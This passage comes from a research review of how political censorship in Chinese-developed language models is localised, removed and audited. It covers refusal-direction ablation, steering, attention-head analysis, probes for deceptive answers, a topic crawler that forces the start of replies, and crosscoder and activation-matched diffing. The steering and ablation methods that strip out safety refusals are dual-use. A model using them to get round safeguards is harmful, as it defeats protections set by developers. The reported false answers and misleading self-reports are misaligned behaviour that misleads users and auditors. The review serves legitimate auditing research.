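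The inference also fails for responses that aren't refusals. These experiments mostly count open refusals or harmful answers, so they provide little evidence about models that deflect or give slanted accounts. A direction that controls whether a model says "I can't help with that" doesn't necessarily control which facts the model leaves out. Political restrictions often take the form of deflection, slant or omission, so they need their own intervention experiments.

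The range of model sizes tested also limits these findings. Arditi and colleagues' experiments included models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the studies that complicate their account used models of 1.5 to 14 billion. Larger models could have more separate mechanisms, as the larger cones in bigger Qwen models suggest, or they could rely on the same shared control. Almost all the models tested answer without first writing out their reasoning, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

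## Intervention experiments on political restrictions

An intervention can stop a model from refusing political questions without lifting the restriction, because the model may deflect or give slanted answers instead. Researchers therefore have to check what the model writes, as well as whether it answers. Their experiments can also compare political restrictions with safety restrictions, and one political topic with another, which helps show whether restrictions depend on a few features or many.

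### Political and safety directions

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compared two directions in each of five open models. The political direction was the difference between the average activations on 24 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics and on 24 control prompts. The safety direction was calculated the same way from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. If one feature controlled both restrictions, the two directions should be similar.

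In Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 7B, Phi and Yi, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities within 0.07 of zero except for a value of −0.14 in Yi's early layers. In GLM-4, the similarity in the early layers depended on the prompts used to find the political direction. With one set of prompts, it was 0.93 in the early layers and fell to about zero in the late ones. With another set, which covered more topics and a wider range of tones, the early figure was only 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.30.

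Such an estimate can be badly wrong, as the results for Yi show. A first version of Yi's safety direction, computed from only eight pairs of prompts, had a similarity of 0.83 with the model's political direction. With 120 pairs, the similarity was 0.06. The paper attributes the difference to the small sample and recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs, but sample size is probably not the whole explanation. Across random sets of eight pairs from the larger collection, Yi's interval was only 0.10 wide, far too narrow to include both values. The original eight pairs probably also differed in content from the larger collection.

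Small cosine similarities are also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they seem. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. And Joad and colleagues found that steering along quite different refusal directions had nearly the same effect.

The political direction also separates prompts by subject, whether or not the model refuses them. A subject can trigger refusal even if its direction is not similar to the refusal direction.

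### Changing political refusals alone

A more direct test is to reduce political refusals and see whether safety refusals remain. García-Ferrero and colleagues did this by steering three Qwen models, using 340 prompts on Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of each set that the models refused before and after steering.

| Model | Political, before | Political, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
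|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80B, reasoning | 92.4 | 23.8 | 99 | 99 |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.5 | 34.7 | 98 | 78 |
| 4B, no reasoning | 89.1 | 32.7 | 99 | 55 |

Their judge model counts official talking points as refusals, so the refusal figures for political prompts include slanted answers. They did not aim for zero refusals, because some of the political prompts ask for help with incitement or with acts that carry severe legal penalties.

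García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the largest model represents political and safety refusals separately, while the small ones merge them. The results also depended on the method. They tried eight combinations of training data and formula for the 80-billion-parameter model, and all but the best left refusals of harmful requests at between 81 and 92 per cent. The best result shows that the two kinds of refusal can be separated in this model, but many directions that reduce political refusals also reduce safety refusals.

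Qwen3 8B provides evidence of a link in the other direction. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that removing the safety direction also removed this model's political censorship, even though the safety and political directions were nearly perpendicular. This overstates the result, since the model still refused in 35 per cent of the 48 labelled responses and evaded the question in another 23 per cent. If the effect is real, the two restrictions share some later step that the cosine between their directions doesn't show. The paper treats this shared step as a hypothesis.

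García-Ferrero and colleagues also argue that refusal is spread over many dimensions, because the ten largest coordinates of their steering vector make up only 1.9 per cent of its total magnitude. That percentage doesn't measure how many features control refusal, because a single feature can involve thousands of coordinates. On graph paper, for example, the arrow (4, 3) uses both coordinates but is one direction, and rotating the axes to line up with it would make it (5, 0).

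### One topic or eight

The most direct evidence on whether political restrictions are few or diffuse comes from Qwen3 8B. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, removing a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone cut refusals on Tiananmen from about 100 per cent to zero. Removing a direction computed from prompts on eight topics cut refusals on a broader set only from 23.6 to about 18.4 per cent, or roughly four responses out of 72.

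Separate directions for each topic would explain this. Suppose each of eight topics has its own refusal direction of length 1, and every pair has a cosine similarity of ρ. The average of the eight then has a similarity of

*c* = √((1 + 7ρ) / 8)

with each of them, and removing that average leaves a fraction 1 − *c*² of the score along any one topic's direction. If the topics share a single direction, ρ is 1 and nothing remains. If ρ is 0.5, 44 per cent remains, and if the directions are perpendicular, 88 per cent remains, which would leave most refusals in place.

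However, the comparison changes the test prompts as well as the direction. The paper does not report how well the Tiananmen direction worked on other topics, or how well the pooled direction worked on Tiananmen. Four of the eight Tiananmen prompts had also been used to choose the strength of the intervention. A repeat with separate prompts found almost no refusals after the intervention, but the unmodified model had not refused any of those prompts, so the repeat could not have shown a reduction.

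The paper also reports that removing "the political direction" eliminated refusals in all five models tested. Its methods section defines that direction using prompts on six topics. If that definition applies to this result, pooling topics doesn't always make a direction weak.

A follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), suggests another explanation. It tested Qwen3 8B on 120 prompts from 15 political categories, and the model refused all eight Tiananmen prompts but only one of the other 112. A direction averaged over many topics would then mostly compare answered prompts with other answered prompts and contain little information about refusal. The same problem weakened the directions computed in languages where models rarely refuse.

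When Frank strengthened the political direction instead of weakening it, refusals appeared in other categories, each at a different intervention strength. This fits a shared score on which Tiananmen starts above the refusal threshold and other topics start at various distances below it. The evidence is only suggestive, because a strong enough push along any of many directions can cause refusals.

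García-Ferrero and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a control that spans topics. They built their vector for the 80-billion-parameter model largely from prompts on many Chinese subjects, choosing refused and answered examples by the model's responses. The vector had a large effect even though it combined many subjects. When they reversed its sign, refusals of questions about politics elsewhere, such as the European Union or Britain's health service, rose from 25 to nearly 50 per cent, with little effect on general requests. A stronger intervention raised the figure to 72 per cent, but attempts to reach 100 per cent made the model refuse most general requests too.

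*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also treats the restriction as more unified. It uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns from two models at once. In both Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model, it identifies a latent labeled "Chinese government alignment" and tests it with questions on Tiananmen, Taiwan, Falun Gong and internet controls. However, a model could have a latent that spans all these subjects, representing the government's position in general, and still have learned to refuse only questions on Tiananmen.

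Directions from one model also fail in another. The political direction from Qwen3 8B had a cosine similarity of 0.004 with GLM-4's, and applying it to GLM-4 reduced refusals only from five to four out of 48. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* concludes that the models learned independent representations. But separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, so their directions would usually look unrelated even if both models organised the restriction in the same way.

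### Wrong events in Qwen3 8B

Removing a restriction does not necessarily restore accurate answers. In Qwen3 8B, removing the political direction stopped the refusals, but only 1 per cent of 96 responses were accurate. The model described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when China permitted criticism. About 39 per cent of responses described the wrong event, 20 per cent gave the wrong date, 14 per cent were generic filler and 19 per cent were incoherent.

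*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* attributes this to entanglement, in which the same direction encodes both the restriction and facts about the subject. Suppose a model describes each event with two numbers. In an untangled model, the first number marks restricted topics and the second identifies the event, so Tiananmen might be (8, 3) and Pearl Harbor (0, 7). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 3) and (0, 7), which the model can still tell apart. In an entangled model, the first number also helps identify the event, so Tiananmen might be (8, 7) and Pearl Harbor (0, 7). Setting the first number to zero then turns both into (0, 7), which removes the restriction but also leaves the model unable to tell the events apart.

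The entanglement explanation is plausible, but the intervention itself may have caused some of the errors. At every strength tested in this model, it reversed the political component instead of just removing it, and at the higher strengths the reversed component was much larger than the original. Activations pushed that far outside their normal range could produce wrong events even in a model without entanglement. Removing the safety direction across a range of strengths produced no wrong events, which supports entanglement, but political prompts may have had a smaller component along that direction.

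The other three models, GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Phi-4-mini, described no wrong events. The paper reports that they simply answered the questions once their restriction was gone. The human-coded responses give much weaker support for that claim:

| Condition (32 responses each) | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive | Fabricated or generic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No intervention | 15 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
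| Political direction removed | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety direction removed | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

Removing the political direction raised the number of accurate or partly factual responses from 20 to 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing the safety direction raised it to 25, so this test doesn't show that the political direction has a special role. The models refused only between two and five of 48 prompts before any intervention, so there was little censorship to remove. It is safer to conclude that the intervention left existing factual answers intact in these models, unlike in Qwen3 8B.

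### Refusing without reasoning

Some models handle political and harmful requests in visibly different ways. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, first found a vector that controls refusal in eight chat models of 1.8 to 8 billion parameters. Steering in one direction along this vector reduced the average probability of refusing harmful requests from 66–97 per cent to 2–16 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction made the models refuse many ordinary instructions. These results are consistent with a single mechanism controlling refusal, but the reduction was measured on harmful requests, not political ones.

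Cyberey and Evans then tested three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, comparing 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive in China with 513 harmful requests. On the politically sensitive prompts, the models usually answered without writing anything in the reasoning section, which Cyberey and Evans call "thought suppression". The last column of the table shows how many of the refusals came without any reasoning.

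| Model | Prompts | Refused (%) | Skipped reasoning (%) | Refusals without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B | Harmful | 6.6 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 1.5B | Sensitive | 25.0 | 59.8 | 99 |
| 7B | Harmful | 23.0 | 5.1 | 19 |
| 7B | Sensitive | 32.4 | 75.3 | 97 |
| 32B | Harmful | 25.7 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 32B | Sensitive | 43.6 | 74.8 | 95 |

Almost every political refusal came without reasoning, whereas most refusals of harmful requests followed a passage comparing the request with the model's guidelines. This is good evidence that the two kinds of refusal have at least partly different causes, although a shared mechanism could still produce the final words of both.

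The models skipped their reasoning on a further 33 to 44 per cent of sensitive prompts without using a refusal phrase. Many of these answers followed the government's line. Prompts about Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution, Tiananmen and criticism of Xi Jinping often led to open refusals, while those about Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang more often led to slanted answers.

The behaviour sometimes spread to unrelated requests. When asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, the 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning and wrote about China's core socialist values, although the question didn't mention China. If the model had learned a separate restriction for each listed topic, it is not obvious that any of them would cover that question.

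Cyberey and Evans found a second vector that predicted whether the 7-billion-parameter model would skip its reasoning, and steering along it could suppress or restore that reasoning. A single vector worked across many political subjects, which suggests a shared feature rather than separate learned responses to each subject.

The evidence that restoring the reasoning also restores suppressed knowledge is weaker because it consists of example answers. One answer listed political suppression and censorship among the reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject. In another example, the model's position on Taiwan moved from the One-China principle to acknowledging that the issue is complex and then, with stronger steering, to recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. The Taiwan example shows that steering can change a political position, but it can't establish that the final position had been suppressed.

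### A gate and its amplifiers

Directions show what information affects a refusal, but not which parts of the model use it. Frank looked for those parts among the model's attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Qwen3 8B has 1,152 of them.

A common first step is output attribution, which asks how much each component pushes the final output towards refusal. The score for a component is

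*A* = *x* · *d*,

where *x* is what the component adds to the activation and *d* is a direction that favours refusal words over the start of an ordinary answer. Components with large scores look important. On 120 pairs of sensitive and control prompts, the head that Frank identifies as a gate ranked only 292nd and contributed less than 1 per cent.

Attribution misses this head because it measures only what a component adds directly to the output. The gate works mainly by changing what later heads add, and attribution credits that effect to the later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers. In an invented example, a gate adds 0.1 to the refusal score and five amplifiers add 2 each, for a total of 10.1. Attribution gives the gate 1 per cent of the credit. If disabling the gate also reduces each amplifier's contribution to 1.8, the total falls to 9.0, a loss of 11 per cent.

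Frank found the gate by swapping head activations between matched prompts. An ordinary answer was less probable after the sensitive prompt than after the control prompt, and giving the sensitive prompt the gate's activation from the control closed 1.13 per cent of that gap. The reverse swap moved the control 0.34 per cent of the way towards the sensitive prompt. These effects are small, but none of 10,000 randomised comparisons produced a combined effect as large. Frank tested only ten candidate heads this way, so another head could have a stronger effect.

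Frank next disabled the gate and measured the contributions of the later heads. In Qwen3 8B, five of the six contributed less. Frank found similar arrangements in Phi-4-mini, where three of five later heads contributed less, and Gemma 2 2B, where two of three did. The gate was in a different place in each model, and the Phi and Gemma experiments mainly concerned harmful requests. The results therefore suggest that political and safety refusals can be organised similarly, but not that they share the same heads within one model.

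The term "gate" also overstates how much the head controls. With the head disabled in Phi-4-mini, human raters still classed 32 of 33 responses as refusals. Disabling ten heads across several layers reduced the number to eight. In Gemma, even an intervention on a group of heads changed only one of 30 refusals. Refusal seems to depend on a wider network that includes the feed-forward blocks, the model's other main components, which supplied about 23 per cent of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen.

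Model size may also matter, because in each of four pairs of models from the same family, the strongest single head had a smaller effect in the larger model. A restriction in a frontier model could therefore be harder to trace to one component, even if a few features of the prompt still predict it. Frank screened models of up to 72 billion parameters but ran the full set of tests only on the three small models.

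### What censored models still know

A false answer about Tiananmen could come from suppression or ignorance. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried to separate the two in two Qwen models, using 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects. They took more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't share the Qwen models' restriction, and checked those facts with another model. They then sampled ten answers per question from the Qwen models and recorded whether the answers stated each fact more often than they contradicted it.

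| Model | Facts stated (%) | Facts contradicted (%) | Never mentioned (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, unmodified | 26.5 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| General refusal direction removed | 42.5 | 38.0 | 19.5 |
| Fine-tuned on general honesty data | 73.2 | 20.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, unmodified | 68.8 | 22.2 | 9.0 |
| General refusal direction removed | 85.7 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuned on general honesty data | 77.3 | 16.6 | 6.1 |
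| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The honesty data was unrelated to the sensitive subjects, so it could not have taught the 8-billion-parameter model the additional facts. Most of those facts must already have been in its weights, although some of the more predictable ones could have been guesses. The same holds for much larger models. Prompting techniques that also supplied no relevant facts raised the share of facts stated from 26 to 92 per cent in DeepSeek-R1 and from 40 to 81 per cent in Qwen3.5 397B.

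The general refusal direction is computed without political examples, so the rows on it help show whether politics and safety share a control. Removing it cut the smaller model's refusals from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent of answers, but the model still contradicted 38 per cent of the facts. Its open refusals seem to depend on the same direction as safety refusals, while its falsehoods mostly have another source. In the larger model, removing the direction cut contradictions by more than half.

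These versions of the models had also received light fine-tuning to repair damage from removing the refusal direction. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary chat data could by itself make answers more truthful, so some of the improvement may come from the fine-tuning.

### Detecting false answers

If a model retains the facts, it may also be able to recognise its own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each of the two Qwen models its own earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The 32-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 86 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter model 83 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini scored 92 and 96 per cent respectively on the same two sets of answers.

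How the question was asked mattered a great deal. When asked directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, the smaller model reported inaccuracies in 21 per cent of its untruthful answers and 52 per cent of its truthful ones. An auditor who relied on these reports to identify untruthful answers would do worse than chance. The restriction apparently affects what the model writes about its own answers more than its ability to assess the same text.

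Probes can detect false answers without asking the model anything. Casademunt and colleagues trained simple probes on unrelated examples of honest and dishonest instructions, which scored 71 per cent in the larger model and 83 per cent in the smaller one. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger training set of 163,016 conversations, in which the falsehoods mainly contradict something stated earlier in the conversation. It tested four kinds of probe on the answers that six models developed in China gave to the same 90 questions.

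In every model except the smallest, all four probes had an AUC of at least 98 per cent. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one. The larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer political falsehoods, but the probes still detected them well.

Some of that success may come from tone, since false answers on these subjects often sound like official statements and truthful ones like encyclopedia entries. The test was also easier than an audit would be, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers that a judge model rated as clearly deceptive or fully truthful, which excluded the middle range where many softened answers would fall. Their probes also target false statements, so an answer that omits the killings at Tiananmen but is otherwise accurate could pass as truthful.

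## Finding restrictions that nobody listed in advance

Prompt sets and probes can find restrictions only on subjects that researchers thought to test. To find others, an auditor needs another source of topics. The model itself can suggest topics or predict its own refusals. The auditor can also compare it with a second model, since a restriction that only one model has should appear as a difference between them.

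### Crawling for refused topics

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that explores a model's restrictions much as a search engine explores the web by following links. It starts from one phrase, "a sensitive topic", and repeats three steps:

1. It gives the model a term and elicits a list of related sensitive terms, keeping up to ten. This requires control over how the model's reply begins, because a model may decline to produce such a list when asked outright.
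2. It discards terms that mean nearly the same as ones it already has.
3. It has the model write six requests for help with each new term, then sends those requests back to the model. A term counts as refused if the model declines at least half the time, either to write the requests or to answer them.

Each refused term joins the pool, and the next cycle starts from a term picked at random. Finally, a language model groups the refused terms into topics. The third step matters because a model may name a topic as forbidden and then discuss it freely.

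Rager and colleagues tested the crawler on Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose restrictions were known because its safety training data, which covers 36 topics, is published. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of the topics, or 83 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 31). Asking the model directly what it refuses revealed 28 and took fewer prompts. Both approaches found every topic in the harmful categories. The six topics that both missed include requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking it to share a dream.

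A lead of two topics on one model is weak evidence for the crawler. Nearly any chat model refuses many of the 36 topics, so a generic list of unsafe topics would probably have scored well too. The better argument for crawling is that direct questions failed to reveal the Chinese political topics that the crawler found in a DeepSeek-R1 model.

The crawler's test requests also have to suit the restriction. At first, Rager and colleagues put each term into a fixed question, such as what the model thought of it. This worked for fraud and misinformation, but it missed that the model refused incomplete requests, because a question about incomplete requests is itself complete. They solved this problem by having the model write realistic requests.

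Six requests is a small sample, however. If each request on a topic had an independent 30 per cent chance of refusal, the topic would still reach the threshold 26 per cent of the time. A crawl tests many terms, so an auditor should use more requests to retest the terms it reports.

The crawler can also miss restrictions. It moves from each term to related ones, so it may never reach a restriction on an obscure name that no other term leads to. It also records only refusals, so it would have found no political topics in the Qwen3.5 models that answered every Chinese political question with party talking points. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need a kind of control over replies that the OpenAI, Gemini and Grok APIs did not give callers in 2025. Anthropic's API did, and Rager and colleagues used it to crawl Claude Haiku 3.5.

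### Asking a model to predict its refusals

If models could reliably predict their own refusals, an auditor could ask a model whether it would refuse a request before sending it. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* tested this on four models with its set of 300 requests, each worded three ways, across five levels of harm. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researcher then sent the same request in a new conversation, and an automated classifier labelled the response, counting partial refusals as refusals.

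The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with requests grouped by how often the model actually refused them.

| How often the model refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 20% | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20 to 40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60 to 80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| 80 to 100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
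| **All requests** | **93.0** | **95.7** | **88.9** | **80.0** |

Accuracy falls to between 56 and 79 per cent near the boundary, only partly because the models lack self-knowledge. A model there typically refused one or two of a request's three wordings, so a prediction that ignored the wording could be right for at most two of the three, or 67 per cent. GPT-5.2 was about that accurate. The Claude models did better, so they must have anticipated some of the effects of wording.

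The paper also reports that almost no requests had refusal rates between 40 and 60 per cent, and concludes that models are rarely undecided. With three responses per request, the refusal rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, so the design could hardly have produced a different result.

Overall accuracy also hides the kind of mistake a model makes. Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and failed to predict one only three times. GPT-5.2 made 45 mistakes of the first kind and 55 of the second, which are worse for an auditor because they leave restrictions undiscovered. To separate a model's ability to tell the two outcomes apart from its general tendency to predict refusal, the paper uses a measure from signal detection theory,

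*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The published figures imply that GPT-5.2 predicted about 85 per cent of its refusals and wrongly predicted refusal for about 8 per cent of the requests it answered. This gives *d′* = 1.02 − (−1.38) = 2.40. Among requests that it refused 20 to 40 per cent of the time, *d′* was only 0.51, where 0 would mean no ability to tell the outcomes apart.

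Prediction accuracy also depends on how refusal is defined. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 56.8 per cent, while Llama's barely changed. GPT-5.2 often declines part of a request and helps with the rest, and it evidently predicts a refusal in those cases.

An auditor who uses self-prediction to search for restrictions still has to supply the requests, and saves little by it, since sending the real request usually costs no more than asking for a prediction. The confidence ratings may be more useful. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating to 85 per cent of its predictions and was right on 98.3 per cent of those, which implies about 80 per cent accuracy on the rest. An auditor could use low ratings to choose which requests to repeat and paraphrase. This would work badly for GPT-5.2, because 80 per cent of its wrong predictions had the highest rating.

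Developers openly train models to refuse requests on the ten topics in the experiment, such as weapons and fraud, so the results may not carry over to political restrictions. Doubao refused even to label most of the cases about political organising in China, and the Qwen models that Casademunt and colleagues studied gave unreliable reports about their own false answers.

### Comparing responses

Comparing two models avoids relying on either model's description of itself. The simplest way is to give both the same prompts and have a third model describe how their responses differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) does this with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Its pipeline groups similar differences, summarises each group as a hypothesis and tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The pipeline needs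 only API access and performed about as well as a method that analyses the responses with a sparse autoencoder.

This approach can detect softening because nobody has to specify in advance what kind of difference to look for. Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found an undocumented rise in the use of tables, which a direct count confirmed (from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent of responses). But it can only find differences that appear in the responses. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. The pipeline missed this assumption because few of the prompts would have revealed it.

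Random prompts can miss a narrow restriction. If one ordinary prompt in 1,000 touched the restricted subject, a random set of 1,000 would miss it 37 per cent of the time. Even if the set included one such prompt, a single unusual response would be hard to recognise as part of a pattern.

### Crosscoders

Comparing two models' activations could reveal a difference between them before it affects any response, but subtracting one model's activations from the other's doesn't work without a shared coordinate system. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary of latents for both models. Each latent has a direction in each model, and the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations by adding up the directions of the active latents.

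An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss what is unique to one model, because a latent that helps to rebuild both sets of activations reduces the error more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* therefore divides the dictionary into three parts: latents for model A only, latents for model B only and shared latents. If *x*_A and *x*_B are the two models' activations on the same text, training minimises

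‖*x*_A − *x̂*_A‖² + ‖*x*_B − *x̂*_B‖²,

plus a small term that discourages latents from falling permanently silent. The rebuilt activation *x̂*_A can use only the A-only and shared latents, and *x̂*_B only the B-only and shared ones. An A-only latent therefore gains nothing by being useful to B.

The main comparison was between Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5 per cent (about 6,550) reserved for each model. The researchers trained it on 100 million matched pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chat. Because the models split words into tokens differently, the researchers matched the activations at points where both models had read the same text.

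A language model then described each latent based on the passages that activated it most. The Qwen-only latents included the government alignment latent mentioned earlier, which the paper also calls the Chinese Communist Party alignment feature. It responds to text about human rights and political dissent in China. Narrower Qwen-only latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. The Llama-only latents included one for claims of American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

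### Steering checks and false positives

A description of the text that activates a latent doesn't show how the latent affects the model's answers, so the researchers steered each model along the new directions. They used 30 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 (open discussion) through 3 (refusal or smooth deflection) to 5 (propaganda). Strengthening the party alignment latent in Qwen moved answers towards propaganda, and weakening it moved them towards open discussion. In one example, the unmodified model refused to explain what happened on 4 June 1989, but it attempted an account when the latent was weakened.

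A single latent therefore affected both refusal and slant, although narrower restrictions might not disappear with it.

The American exceptionalism latent had a similar effect on Llama's answers about the United States. Neither latent had much effect in the other model. When the researchers steered Qwen on questions about other countries, it began writing about the Chinese Communist Party, which suggests that its latent isn't a general propaganda latent.

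The researchers also tested whether each latent was really exclusive. They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate the latent's direction. They then steered both models, and a judge rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effect did not carry over at all. All the political latents scored 5.

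Latents for hiking trails in Llama and for the Django web framework in Qwen also scored high, although both models can presumably discuss both subjects. A high score shows that the linear map failed to carry the effect from one model to the other, which is a much weaker finding than a difference in the models' behavior.

False positives are the method's main problem. The design reserves about 6,550 latents for each model whether or not the models differ in that many ways. Across both models, more than 9,000 of these latents were active and had descriptions that matched their text well, too many to check by hand. A language model flagged 251 Qwen latents and 351 Llama latents as potentially important. Most concerned general safety subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and many had close counterparts on the other model's "exclusive" list. Both models refused such requests in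 similar ways. The main results present five of the 602 flagged latents, all with clear political steering effects.

The flagging step also brings back some of the guesswork the method was meant to avoid. Its instructions list concerns such as discrimination, deception and censorship, and a general category for anything else worrying. A latent behind a restriction on a company's name might look harmless and so never reach a human reader.

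The researchers also expected to find the party alignment latent, because earlier work, including the crawl by Rager and colleagues, had suggested it. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, gives stronger evidence of discovery because it revealed a GPT-OSS latent for copyright refusals that the researchers had not known about. Strengthening this latent made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a sandwich recipe. Weakening it reduced refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work.

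Results also vary between training runs. The party alignment latent appeared in all five runs with the divided dictionary, and the American exceptionalism latent appeared in four. Among the three runs that differed only in their random seed, a Hong Kong latent appeared in two, a Taiwan latent in two and a Falun Gong latent in one. An auditor therefore can't count a model's political restrictions by counting latents in a single run, and could easily miss a narrow restriction.

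For each comparison, collecting the activations took about 24 hours on three high-end graphics processors, each training run took another 24 hours on one processor, and describing the latents took roughly 500,000 queries to a language model. The paper reports that the method can work poorly when comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, which limits its use for an auditor who wants to know which stage of training added a restriction.

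### Activation-matched fine-tuning

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained one model to imitate the other and looked for prompts on which the imitation failed, rather than for features that differ between the models.

The auditor starts with a suspect model and a public reference model, and fine-tunes the reference until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few or none of these prompts should touch a narrow restriction, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the restriction. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures how far apart they are. If *a*ₗ(*x*) is the suspect's activation at layer *l* on the last token of prompt *x*, and *b*ₗ(*x*) is the reference's, the residual is

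*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖*a*ₗ(*x*) − *b*ₗ(*x*)‖.

In the graph-paper picture, with one layer, a question about baking might be at (1, 2) in the suspect and (1, 2.1) in the reference, giving a residual of 0.1. A question about a censored protest might be at (5, 6) in the suspect and (2, 2) in the reference, giving a residual of 5. A second version of the score uses cosine similarity to compare only the angles between the activations. Neither version requires the suspect to generate an answer.

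The wider set contained 518 groups of ten prompts. The researchers had a language model write them to cover ordinary requests, without telling it which behaviours were under test, but specified a few groups close to those behaviours by hand. They averaged the residual within each group and expressed it as a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts.

For Qwen2.5 7B, with its base version as the reference, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518. Its *z*-score was 4.4 by distance and 3.6 by angle. If scores followed a normal curve, the chance that any of 518 harmless groups would reach 4.4 is about 0.3 per cent, and the chance that any would reach 3.6 is about 8 per cent. As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the procedure with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and the same group scored below the harmless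 average. Training a model to chat therefore does not by itself produce the effect.

The signal was much weaker in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with a *z*-score of about 1.8 by distance and 0.9 by angle. Around 20 of 518 harmless groups would reach 1.8 by chance. An auditor who didn't already suspect a restriction on Chinese politics would have had little reason to pick out that group.

A large residual also doesn't show what kind of difference the auditor has found. Qwen's post-training could have taught it to refuse questions about Chinese politics, slant its answers to them, or discuss the subject in more detail, and any of these could change its activations. One passage in the paper describes the behaviour as deliberately trained in, but the limitations section states that the comparison can't establish intent.

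Tests on models with implanted behaviours support the method more clearly. One model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. No prompt group contained that exact trigger, but the group on Harry Potter scored about 6 and the group on obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3. An auditor may therefore need only prompts that are close in meaning to the trigger. This approach fails when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because nothing else is close to it in meaning.

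The results depend heavily on the reference model. When the researchers audited two implanted behaviours in Qwen using a Llama reference, the *z*-scores on the actual triggers fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and few or no relevant groups remained in the top ten. A closely related reference gives a stronger signal but is more likely to share the audited model's restrictions. If Qwen's base model had already learned a restriction from its pretraining data, the closely related reference would have had it too, and the residual could have stayed small.

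Each audit takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on frontier models.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Needs weights | Needs a reference model | Can find softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic crawler | No, but needs control over how replies begin | No | No |
| Self-prediction | No | No | Only partial refusals |
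| Comparing responses | No | Yes | Yes, if the prompts happen to trigger it |
| Crosscoder | Yes, for both models | Yes | Yes, after steering |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes, for both models | Yes | Yes, but doesn't distinguish it from refusal |

The three methods that compare models miss any restriction that both models share. If two models learned the same taboo from similar web text, comparing them would not reveal it, however strong it was. An auditor can reduce this risk by using several reference models from different developers, although activation matching loses much of its sensitivity when the reference comes from another family. The crawler doesn't have this problem because it needs no reference model.

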